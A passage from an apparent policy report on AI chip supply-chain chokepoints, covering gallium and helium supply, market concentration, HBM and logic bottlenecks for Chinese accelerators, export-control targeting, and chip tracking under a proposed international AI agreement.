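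China's controls probably did not cause most of that fall either. If wafer imports had continued at their 2022 pace, they would have reached 247 tonnes by the time licensing began in August 2023. The total for all of 2023 was only 163 tonnes, so imports must have been falling already. China also supplied less than 5% of the wafers before the controls. Weak demand or full warehouses may explain much of the decline, and there is no sign in the data that an important American factory stopped for lack of gallium.

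Gallium prices point to tighter supply outside China. High-purity gallium reached about $2,350 a kilogram in Europe in May 2026, according to SMM's *Ex-China High-Purity Gallium Prices Continued to Rise Sharply* (2026). That month Trading Economics listed gallium in China at 2,200 yuan a kilogram, or a little over $300. The Chinese price is probably for ordinary metal, so extra purification accounts for part of the sevenfold gap. But Kumar and Kotasthane find that international retail prices for high-purity gallium have more than tripled since the start of 2023.

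Buyers got around the ban in several ways. Some stocked up in advance, and China's share of American gallium arsenide wafer imports jumped from under 1% to 79% in November 2024, the month before the ban. Others bought recycled metal, which is most of what Canada and Japan sell. Trade through third countries is easiest to see for antimony. In the five months after the ban, the United States imported roughly as much antimony oxide from Thailand and Mexico as in the previous three years combined, though neither country mines much antimony.

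China can close some of these routes by restricting exports to the countries in between. It stopped gallium exports to Japan for four months in early 2026, during a dispute over Taiwan, then shipped 6 tonnes in May, according to *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026). Germanium shipments to Japan were still on hold in June. China's total gallium exports have swung from more than 15 tonnes in one month to 3 kg in another.

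### Building other refineries

The United States uses so little gallium that a few new plants could end its dependence on China. The Greek company Metlen plans to start production in 2027 and reach 50 tonnes a year by 2028, according to Move the Needle's *Europe can produce gallium. Who will buy it?* (2026). Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement* reports that an American technology company has agreed to buy about a quarter of the annual output, or 12.5 tonnes, which is two thirds of American consumption. In Australia, the American, Australian and Japanese governments are backing a plant for another 100 tonnes at an Alcoa alumina refinery.

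The American projects are at an earlier stage. The Department of War has granted $29.9 million for a demonstration plant in Louisiana that would recover gallium from industrial waste. Metallium, an Australian company, plans to extract gallium from scrap electronics at a plant in Texas, according to Argus Media. Akimitsu cites an estimate that existing bauxite and zinc processing could yield five times the world's current gallium production, so production is not limited by a lack of raw material.

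Low prices threaten these plants more than a lack of ore does. China can make 1,600 tonnes of gallium a year but made only about 900 in 2025, and its idle capacity is about six times the total capacity outside China. Metlen's 50 tonnes would bring in $29 million a year at the 2025 American import price, but about $16 million at the Chinese price. European customers have been reluctant to sign long-term contracts, perhaps because they expect cheap Chinese metal to return.

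Akimitsu recommends price floors or guaranteed purchases for this reason, as do Kumar and Kotasthane. The US government has tried this with rare earths. In 2025 it promised MP Materials, which runs a mine and refinery in California, at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia the same year. Capacity for these heavier rare earths is still small outside China, and replacing Chinese supply will probably take longer for them than for gallium.

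### Japan's restrictions on South Korea

In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three chemicals: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans wafers; photoresists for EUV lithography; and fluorinated polyimide, a film for flexible displays. Japanese officials cited weaknesses in South Korea's export controls. The South Korean government saw the requirement as retaliation for court rulings that ordered Japanese companies to compensate Koreans for wartime forced labour. Japan had supplied over 90% of South Korea's imported photoresist and polyimide and 44% of its hydrogen fluoride.

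Samsung and SK Hynix did not report stopping any production line for lack of these chemicals. South Korea's chip exports fell by about a quarter that year, but memory prices had started falling before the restrictions. Japan approved a first shipment of photoresist after about five weeks. The episode therefore shows how companies respond to an unreliable supplier, but it provides little evidence of how long they could have lasted with no supply.

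South Korean companies replaced Japanese hydrogen fluoride fastest. Soulbrain expanded its production of the high-purity liquid, and SK Materials began making the gas in 2020. Imports of the chemical from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to less than $10 million in 2020, and the Japanese producers lost much of a market they had dominated. Polyimide mattered less than expected, partly because Samsung switched to very thin glass for some folding phones.

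Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japan still supplied over three quarters of South Korea's photoresist imports in 2022. Trade figures understate the dependence on Japanese companies, because some of the new supply came from a Belgian plant partly owned by Japan's JSR, and another Japanese company, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo, makes resist inside South Korea. Samsung did approve an EUV resist from a South Korean firm, Dongjin Semichem, but only after more than two years. Japan lifted the restrictions in March 2023.

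The difference lies mostly in how easily a buyer can check a substitute. Hydrogen fluoride is a single compound, and a laboratory can measure its purity. A photoresist is a secret mixture that its maker has adjusted for particular layers, and a chipmaker has to run many wafers to test whether a substitute works as well. A laboratory can also measure gallium's purity, which is a good reason to expect China's hold on it to weaken if prices outside China stay high. Japan's position in EUV resist looks more durable, though Japan has not used it against China as it did against South Korea.

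### Helium from Qatar

Helium is also easy to test, but no factory can make it. In an etching tool, helium flows between the wafer and the chuck holding it, carrying heat away from the wafer. Hydrogen also conducts heat well, but it burns. Companies extract helium from natural gas, and Qatar supplies about a third of the world's total as a by-product of its liquefied gas exports. These shipments leave through the Strait of Hormuz, beside Iran. Large reserves are hard to hold because liquid helium slowly boils away, and a shipping container keeps it for only about six weeks.

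The war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026 endangered this route, and South Korean chipmakers buy much of their helium from Qatar. The war did not stop their production, and Bernstein estimates that both Samsung and SK Hynix earned more from HBM in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Sales figures cannot show how much helium failed to arrive or what the companies paid for replacements, especially while memory prices were rising. Chipmakers can recycle some of their helium and outbid most other users, so laboratories and welders would probably run short first.

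## Comparing the cases: which items matter most

The Netherlands supplies all the world's EUV machines, and China supplies almost all the world's primary gallium. Losing access to the machines may hold China back until the 2030s, but American chip factories kept running after Chinese gallium stopped arriving. A useful ranking should therefore consider, along with market shares, how much of each component AI companies already use, how the components combine in an accelerator, and how long a country's stockpiles would last.

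### Concentration

American antitrust officials measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of the suppliers' squared market shares multiplied by 10,000:

HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

SK Hynix had about 57% of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025. If its two rivals had 22% and 21%, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is based on the sum of squared market shares, is 10,000 × (0.3249 + 0.0484 + 0.0441) = 4,174. US antitrust officials consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A market with about 2.4 equal-sized suppliers (10,000 / 4,174) would have the same index.

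Akimitsu compiled the index for the whole AI supply chain in July 2026. The index is lowest for customer-facing services and highest for machines and refined minerals.

| Market | HHI | Equal-sized suppliers | Shares counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | About 1,150 | 8.7 | Firm |
| Cloud services | 1,410 | 7.1 | Firm |
| Chip-design software | 2,030 | 4.9 | Firm |
| HBM | 4,174 | 2.4 | Firm |
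| Advanced packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 | Firm |
| Rare-earth refining | 8,100 | 1.2 | Country |
| Gallium | 9,804 | 1.0 | Country |
| EUV machines | 10,000 | 1.0 | Firm |

Some of the inputs are old. The EUV figure comes from 2021 and 2022 sources, though ASML is still the only maker of EUV machines, and the rare-earth figure is for 2024. Akimitsu has no index for leading-edge logic, only a 92% share for Taiwan from a 2021 source.

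Counterpoint's shares of the HBM market for the second quarter of 2026 (50%, 33% and 18%) give an index of about 3,900 by firm, lower than in 2025 because Samsung had gained on SK Hynix. But both companies are South Korean, and the index by country rises over the same period from about 6,600 to 7,200. The index by firm is the relevant one for a buyer worried about prices, and the index by country for one worried about export bans or a war in Korea. The two can differ widely. Akimitsu puts the index for developers of leading AI models at around 490 by firm and over 5,500 by country, because most of the firms are American or Chinese.

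A supplier with a high index may still be easy to replace. Akimitsu argues that a high index indicates a real constraint in these markets because each covers a single production step that buyers cannot avoid. Buyers therefore can't switch to a different product, but they may be able to find a new supplier of the same one. Gallium has almost the same index as EUV machines, yet a few plants already planned could replace Chinese gallium for American buyers. The index also ignores what buyers already own. Immersion lithography machines would have an index of about 9,700, assuming ASML made all those that Nikon did not in 2024, but China already has several hundred of them.

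### How much of the supply AI companies use

Epoch AI estimated the share of each component's world supply that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon used for their AI chips in 2025. In its first estimate, the four companies used over 90% of HBM and of CoWoS packaging but only about 12% of logic wafers at 3–5 nm.

Few of these quantities are public, so Epoch AI had to infer them. TSMC, for example, earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers in the last quarter of 2025. At about $20,000 each, that is 400,000 wafers. If TSMC has 90% of world capacity, the world total is about 445,000. For packaging, Epoch AI drew a straight line between trade-press estimates of TSMC's capacity at the end of each year. It measured HBM in dollars, using the memory makers' statements about their sales.

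To estimate demand, Epoch AI multiplied the number of chips of each type by what one chip needs, and allowed for losses. One million B300s contain two million logic dies. At 60 dies per wafer, an 80% logic yield and a 98% packaging yield, they take about 42,500 logic wafers. If 12 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, they also take about 85,000 CoWoS wafers. In the last quarter of 2025, the logic wafers would have been less than 7% of the world's 5 nm-class wafers, but the CoWoS wafers would have taken up roughly 40% of TSMC's packaging capacity.

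A chip uses its components weeks before it ships, so purchases have to be compared with earlier supply. Epoch AI first assumed a lag of 16 weeks for logic and eight for HBM and packaging. Chips shipped in 2025 therefore used logic wafers from roughly September 2024 to August 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that supply as a third of 2024's output plus two thirds of 2025's. Because the HBM market is growing fast, it was worth about $35 billion in 2025 but only $31.6 billion in the lagged period, which makes the same purchases about a tenth larger as a share of the market.

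Epoch AI used Monte Carlo simulation to account for uncertain numbers, such as yields and wafer prices. It gave each number a range of values, with the most likely value in the middle. A computer picked a random value from every range, calculated the shares, and repeated this many times. The median became the estimate, and the range containing 90% of the results became the margin of error. If the ranges are sensible, the results show how much the guesses affect the estimate. The simulation cannot reveal a mistake that affects every run, such as crediting Nvidia's revenue to the wrong chip.

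Epoch AI later refined the method and shortened the logic lag to ten weeks, because TSMC records revenue when it ships finished wafers. The full-year shares became about 90% for HBM, 87% for packaging and 10% for logic. The quarterly figures show how these shares changed over time. The four companies used 98–99% of packaging capacity in late 2024 and early 2025, then 83–86% as TSMC expanded. Their share of HBM rose from about 64% at the end of 2024 to 97% a year later. Quarterly figures are less reliable than annual totals, especially the 97% for HBM, which depends on assumptions about Nvidia's inventory.

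These shares limit how much more AI companies could get by outbidding other buyers. With 97% of HBM already, they could get at most 3% more, compared with 19% more packaging at 84% and ten times as much logic at 10%. That is why Epoch AI considers HBM the bottleneck now that packaging has eased. It puts the packaging share at 80–85% and expects advanced logic to tighten next, because chips such as Nvidia's Rubin are moving to 3 nm. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* includes a TrendForce projection consistent with packaging easing, in which the shortfall in CoWoS supply shrinks from about 20% to 10% during 2026.

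The method finds bottlenecks, but it would miss many chokepoints. AI companies don't buy EUV machines or photoresist, so neither appears in the results, although TSMC could not make their chips without them. The four companies are also all American, and China's shortages look different.

### The scarcest input sets the output

A simple model connects the components. If every accelerator needs fixed amounts of logic, memory and packaging, then

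accelerators = min(logic dies ÷ dies per chip, HBM stacks ÷ stacks per chip, packaging capacity)

Suppose that each year a country can obtain 3 million working logic dies and 4.8 million HBM stacks, and package 1 million accelerators. Each accelerator uses two dies and eight stacks.

| Supply | Logic allows | Memory allows | Packaging allows | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 million | 600,000 | 1 million | 600,000 |
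| Twice as much logic | 3 million | 600,000 | 1 million | 600,000 |
| 50% more HBM | 1.5 million | 900,000 | 1 million | 900,000 |
| Twice as much HBM | 1.5 million | 1.2 million | 1 million | 1 million |

Doubling the logic supply adds no accelerators, because the extra dies have no memory to go with them. Doubling the memory supply adds 400,000 accelerators instead of 600,000, because packaging then becomes the limit.

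In practice, designers can change the components a chip uses. Huawei put ordinary memory in its 950PR, and Nvidia has considered less HBM for Rubin Ultra. A shortage therefore reduces output by less than the model predicts, but it also makes the chips worse.

A stockpile raises output only until it runs out. In the example, 2.4 million stored HBM stacks would allow 300,000 extra accelerators. Production would reach 900,000 for a year and then fall back to 600,000, so one good year would reveal little about the next. For a material that factories use up, the length of the damage is roughly

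time without supply = time to replace the supplier − time the stockpile lasts

If replacing a material takes three years and the stockpile lasts one, factories go without it for two years. But a factory keeps the machines it has, so a ban on new ones mostly stops growth, and existing output declines only as the machines wear out. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, a CSET policy brief, makes this distinction and concludes that a ban on photoresists could shrink China's existing advanced production sooner than a ban on equipment.

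Khan also listed, for each chokepoint, the smallest group of governments that would have to act together. The Netherlands could deny EUV machines by itself, and the United States could do the same with design software. Denying immersion machines would take both the Netherlands and Japan. Advanced ion implanters would take the United States, Japan and Taiwan, and advanced photoresists would take Japan, the United States and South Korea. The photoresist list is broader than market shares suggest, since Japanese firms make almost all EUV photoresists.

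By Khan's criteria, a chokepoint lasts longer if the item is a physical thing that is hard to steal or copy, is expensive, depends on skills that nobody can fully write down, and comes from few suppliers for natural economic reasons. EUV machines meet all four. Gallium comes from few suppliers, but it is cheap and its chemistry is well known. In 2021 Khan rated the risk of a Chinese gallium ban as only moderate, partly because other countries could expand production, and events since 2023 have largely supported that rating. But the map includes neither HBM nor advanced packaging, which have limited AI chip production most since 2024, so governments need to redraw such maps every few years.

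### The cases side by side

The replacement times below are for China in the equipment, HBM and accelerator rows, and for the United States in the packaging and minerals rows. The last two columns are rough judgements of how a complete cut-off would affect the country that lost the item.

| Item | Main suppliers | Who could deny it | Time to replace | Stockpiling | Effect on training | Effect on inference |
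|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | ASML | Netherlands, or the US and Germany through parts | 2030s | China has none | Large and lasting | Large, but less so for decode |
| Immersion DUV machines | ASML, Nikon | Netherlands and Japan | Early 2030s for 7 nm | Several hundred in China | Small at first, large if repairs stop | Same |
| Etching, deposition and inspection tools | Applied Materials, Lam, KLA, Tokyo Electron | US and Japan | Partly done for cleaning and etching, longest for inspection | Heavy buying before controls | Slows new factories | Same |
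| Advanced logic dies | TSMC | Taiwan and the US, or China by blockade | US: 2027–2030; China: 2030s | Possible, as Huawei showed | Very large | Very large for prefill, less for decode |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | Taiwan, or China by blockade | 2028–2029 | Only as finished chips | Very large | Very large |
| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | US and South Korea | About 2028 for large volumes | 13 million stacks, mostly used | Large | Very large for decode |
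| AI accelerators | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD | US | Partly done, but years behind through 2030 | Easy, and old chips keep working | Very large | Large |
| Gallium | Chinese refineries | China | 2027–2028 | Easy | Very small | Very small |
| Heavy rare earths | Chinese refineries | China | Longer than gallium | Possible | Indirect, through toolmakers | Same |
| EUV photoresist | Four Japanese firms | Japan | Over two years | Spoils within about a year | Very large once stocks run out | Same |
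| Helium | Qatar, about a third | Iran, by threatening shipping | Partly, through recycling and other producers | About six weeks in containers | Small while chipmakers can outbid others | Same |

The MATCH Act has no row because it would tighten control over several of these items instead of adding a new one. It would mainly affect immersion machines, where a ban on repairs would matter more than a ban on sales.

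For the United States, the most dangerous dependence is on Taiwan's packaging lines. American factories already make some advanced dies but have to send them to Taiwan for packaging, so a blockade would cut off almost all new accelerators at once. Losing EUV photoresist would do similar damage, but it comes from an ally with little reason to withhold it. Gallium belongs near the bottom of the list despite its index of 9,804.

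For China, HBM and finished accelerators matter most over the next two years or so, and lithography after that.

### Does logic or memory limit China?

Analysts disagree about which component holds Chinese AI chips back most. Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that it was memory, and Epoch AI reaches the same conclusion for 2026. Zakaria, in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, calls HBM the key bottleneck to China's catching up in advanced AI chips. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that the main constraint is logic manufacturing, because SMIC's N+3 process works for phone processors but its low yields will make it unsuitable for large data-centre chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* treats factory capacity and HBM as two separate bottlenecks.

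The smallest-input model shows what they would have to settle. Huawei's Ascend 950 uses two N+3 dies of about 400 square millimetres, and about 143 of them fit on a wafer. Suppose SMIC gives half its advanced wafers to these dies. That is 10,000 a month if Nikkei's figure for China is right, or 30,000 by the higher estimate from Patel and colleagues for 2026. The simple yield formula then gives these limits:

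| Defects per cm² | Yield | Accelerators a year from 10,000 wafers a month | Accelerators a year from 30,000 wafers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 3.9 million | 11.6 million |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.2 million | 3.5 million |
| 1 | 2% | 160,000 | 470,000 |

Epoch AI's estimates imply that Huawei has enough memory of all kinds for about 1.07 million Ascend 950s in 2026. Memory is the limit if SMIC has fewer than about 0.5 defects per square centimetre at the lower wafer figure, or about 0.8 at the higher one. Above those levels, TechInsights is right that logic is the limit.

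The evidence on SMIC's defect density is inconsistent. Epoch AI assumes a 70% yield for a 137-square-millimetre phone processor, which would mean about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The 2025 forecasts of 20–30% yields on SMIC's newest process would mean about 0.9–1.2 defects per square centimetre on a die of that size.

Huawei's plans suggest that the lower defect densities are more realistic. It reportedly intends to ship 750,000 of the 950PR this year. At one defect per square centimetre, that would take almost 48,000 wafers a month, more than twice Nikkei's figure for the whole country. Huawei could salvage some imperfect dies by switching off the faulty parts, but probably not enough to close such a gap. If Huawei comes close to its target, SMIC's yields must be good enough for memory to be the main constraint in 2026. The high price of the 950DT, the version with faster memory,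 also suggests that memory is the main constraint.

A more optimistic estimate of Chinese memory production would change this conclusion, but it looks too high, because in October CXMT was still preparing limited production of HBM3E. AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory* forecast enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for about 600,000 accelerators with eight stacks each, or 4.8 million stacks. That is almost four times the national total implied by Epoch AI's figures. With that much memory, Huawei could run out of logic dies before memory at ordinary defect rates.

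TechInsights' concern will probably matter more later, as memory becomes less of a constraint and logic more of one. According to Epoch AI, Huawei plans to quadruple the performance of its chips between the Ascend 950 and the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, while SMIC's next process will be only about 20% denser. If the rest of the improvement came entirely from more silicon, each accelerator would need about 3.3 times as much logic area. Better circuit design could provide part of it, so the increase may be smaller. Over the same period, CXMT plans to devote far more wafers to HBM.

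### Choosing what to deny

Denying a rival the item that currently limits its output reduces that output at once, but a government that wants a lasting effect may do better to deny a different item.

In the earlier example, memory limits the country to 600,000 accelerators, while its logic supply would be enough for 1.5 million. Suppose a ban cuts the logic supply in half, the memory supply grows by 50% a year, and packaging keeps up. At first the ban doesn't reduce output. After a year, memory would allow 900,000 accelerators, but logic allows only 750,000. A year later, the ban reduces output by 600,000. Cutting the original memory supply in half would reduce output by 300,000 immediately, but that loss would shrink as new memory factories opened.

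The ban on EUV machines worked like the logic ban in this example. SMIC did not need many of them in 2019, but they have become more important as its competitors have moved to finer nodes. Early bans also cost sellers less. Khan projected that China would spend $9.6 billion in 2021 on tools for 45 nm and below but nothing on tools for 5 nm and below, so banning only the latter would have cost toolmakers no immediate sales.

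A ban on the current bottleneck gives buyers the strongest reason to stockpile, as Chinese companies did with HBM in December 2024. Buyers can only stockpile items that were on sale to them before the ban.

Khan favoured lithography as the simplest single target. Without the right lithography machines, Chinese factories would have little use for the most advanced etching and deposition tools, and officials would have fewer licences to review. But Khan also argues that a rival facing one ban can put all its subsidies into developing the banned item. Wider controls force it to replace many items at once and protect against a surprise breakthrough in any one of them. They also require more governments to cooperate for longer.

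The choice of what to deny depends just as much on how soon a government expects AI to become decisive. If the next two years are critical, HBM and finished accelerators are the items to deny, because a ban on machines would take too long to have much effect. If the contest lasts until the late 2030s, lithography is the better choice, since China will probably be making plenty of HBM long before it can make EUV machines in volume.

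### Counting chips under an agreement

The same concentration would help governments that wanted to limit AI together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban very large training runs. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. One eight-chip B300 server exceeds that limit, so inspectors would need to know where almost every new AI chip went.

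Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think it is technically feasible for inspectors to follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its data centre. Inspectors could do this because so few companies make the chips, the memory and the EUV machines. Secret factories for frontier chips are too large and complex to be a realistic threat yet. The paper leaves out legal and commercial objections, which would be considerable because companies guard their production data closely.

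*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes some of the tools, including records of every transfer along the supply chain, inspectors and cameras in factories, and audits of inventories. With several concentrated steps, inspectors can check one company's records against another's. If a packaging plant reports making one million accelerators with eight HBM stacks each and a 98% yield, it should have used about 8.2 million stacks. If the memory makers report delivering 10 million, the missing 1.8 million would be enough for about 225,000 more accelerators.

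Epoch AI's estimates have already worked a little like such an audit. In the last quarter of 2024, the four American companies they cover did not account for 36% of the world's HBM, a share worth about $2.65 billion. Chinese stockpiling explains much of that gap. In the next quarter, after the export controls took effect, the gap fell to 15%.

However, outside estimates are too rough for enforcing an agreement. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, and an error of two percentage points in the assumed yield would hide 118,000 of them. That is more than the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that training a frontier model may take, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Inspectors would therefore need factory records, and they would also have to check who the customers were. TSMC knew exactly how many dies it had sold to Sophgo but did not know that they were going to Huawei.

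Existing chips are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has located facilities with only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although it looked only for large sites. It could trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones.

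Barnett also cites estimates that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, a training run that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 120 in four years. Running a finished model can take just a few chips. Counting chips therefore restrains training better than it restrains the use of existing models, and it becomes less effective the longer governments wait.

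Export controls complicate chip tracking because they encourage China to build a separate supply chain. Barnett warns that tracking new chips would become much harder if production spread. An agreement that included China could put inspectors in SMIC's and CXMT's factories, which are still few. If China stayed outside, Koopmanschap and Barten's plan would require halting production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Foreign suppliers can help enforce that halt while Chinese factories depend on their machines and parts, but they lose some of that power each time China successfully replaces one of their products.
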